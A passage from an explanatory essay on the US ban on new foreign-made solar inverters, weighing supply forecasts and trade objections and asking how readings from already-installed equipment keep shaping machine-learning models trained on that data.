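Solar and power companies worry about supply. Martin reports that the agencies found that US-headquartered manufacturers accounted for only 7% of American inverter shipments in 2020. Sungrow, a Chinese company that is one of the world's two largest inverter manufacturers along with Huawei, told investors and reporters before the listing that American brands held about 10% of the market. According to Xu, the company said that China had needed 20 years to build its supply chain and that the United States might need five. Sungrow had an interest in discouraging a ban, but its market figure is close to the one the US government used to justify the ban.

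Other forecasts disagree about how quickly American factories can fill the gap. Electrek's *Trump weaponizes FCC to ban new foreign-made connected solar inverters* cites the testing company Intertek CEA, which expects American factories to supply 40% of combined solar and battery demand in 2027. In *US manufacturing poised to meet new inverter demand*, Wood Mackenzie counts announced plans for more than 100 gigawatts of annual manufacturing capacity by the end of that year and thinks buyers should have alternatives, though at higher prices. Both forecasts could be right if many of the planned factories open late or never open. In the meantime, developers can use the models that the FCC has already authorised.

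Project DisCo, a policy site of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objects to restrictions based on where a product is made. The association's researchers estimate that the FCC's recent restrictions of this type could add about $4.4 billion to supply-chain costs over five years. Project DisCo argues that equipment from a close ally does not pose the same risk as equipment from a rival, and that a narrower rule would cost much less. This objection seems right if the concern is who can alter a reading. The listing treats German and Chinese inverters alike, although a German one could give an operator the independent instrument it needs.

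A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce made the broader accusation that the United States stretches the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products*, 2026). The charge of discrimination is hard to support because the listing covers inverters from every foreign country. The charge of protectionism has more support, since a manufacturer wins an exemption by promising to move production to the United States, not by passing a security test. Hendel (2026), in *Trump admin bans foreign-made robots, power gear amid fears of Chinese influence*, notes that the ban suits President Trump's aim of holding back clean energy. An industrial motive doesn't rule out a real security risk, but it does mean operators shouldn't treat the listing as a technical finding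 about any product's readings.

For data poisoning, the most relevant objection to the US ban on new foreign-made inverters is that equipment already installed will keep reporting data. In Canary Media's *Trump admin bans ‘new’ foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?*, Joe Shangraw of Wood Mackenzie says that the authorised models will eventually become obsolete, and manufacturers will then have to submit new ones to the FCC. Until then, an operator can lawfully replace a broken inverter with another of the same model.

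### What a ban does for a model trained on old data

A ban can stop a supplier's newer products from adding readings to a training set, but it does not change a model already trained on readings from older products. The FCC does not ask operators in any of its notices on inverters to examine, label or discard readings from listed equipment.

Even an operator that replaces its equipment voluntarily will depend on readings from the old equipment for years. If a utility has 1,000 inverters from one supplier and replaces 100 of them each year with inverters from a company it trusts, the old inverters still produce about 75% of its readings in the third year. If it trains its model on all its readings, including five years from before the replacements began, the old inverters account for about 94% of the data. Defences that need most of the data to be accurate would not be safe to rely on until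 the sixth year, and then only if the model learned from that year's readings alone.

Replacing a sensor can even make a model perform worse. In the earlier example of a motor thermometer that always read 2 degrees too high, the detector began to fail only once the error disappeared. A ban would have the same effect if it led the port to install an accurate thermometer but keep the old model. The staff might well blame the new supplier, because the trouble would begin on the day its thermometer was installed.

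The operator can avoid this by running the old and new instruments side by side for a while before removing the old one. If their readings differ by a steady amount, the operator can correct the archive and retrain the model. If the difference changes over time or appears only in certain conditions, the old readings are unsafe to train on, and the operator has some evidence to show a regulator.
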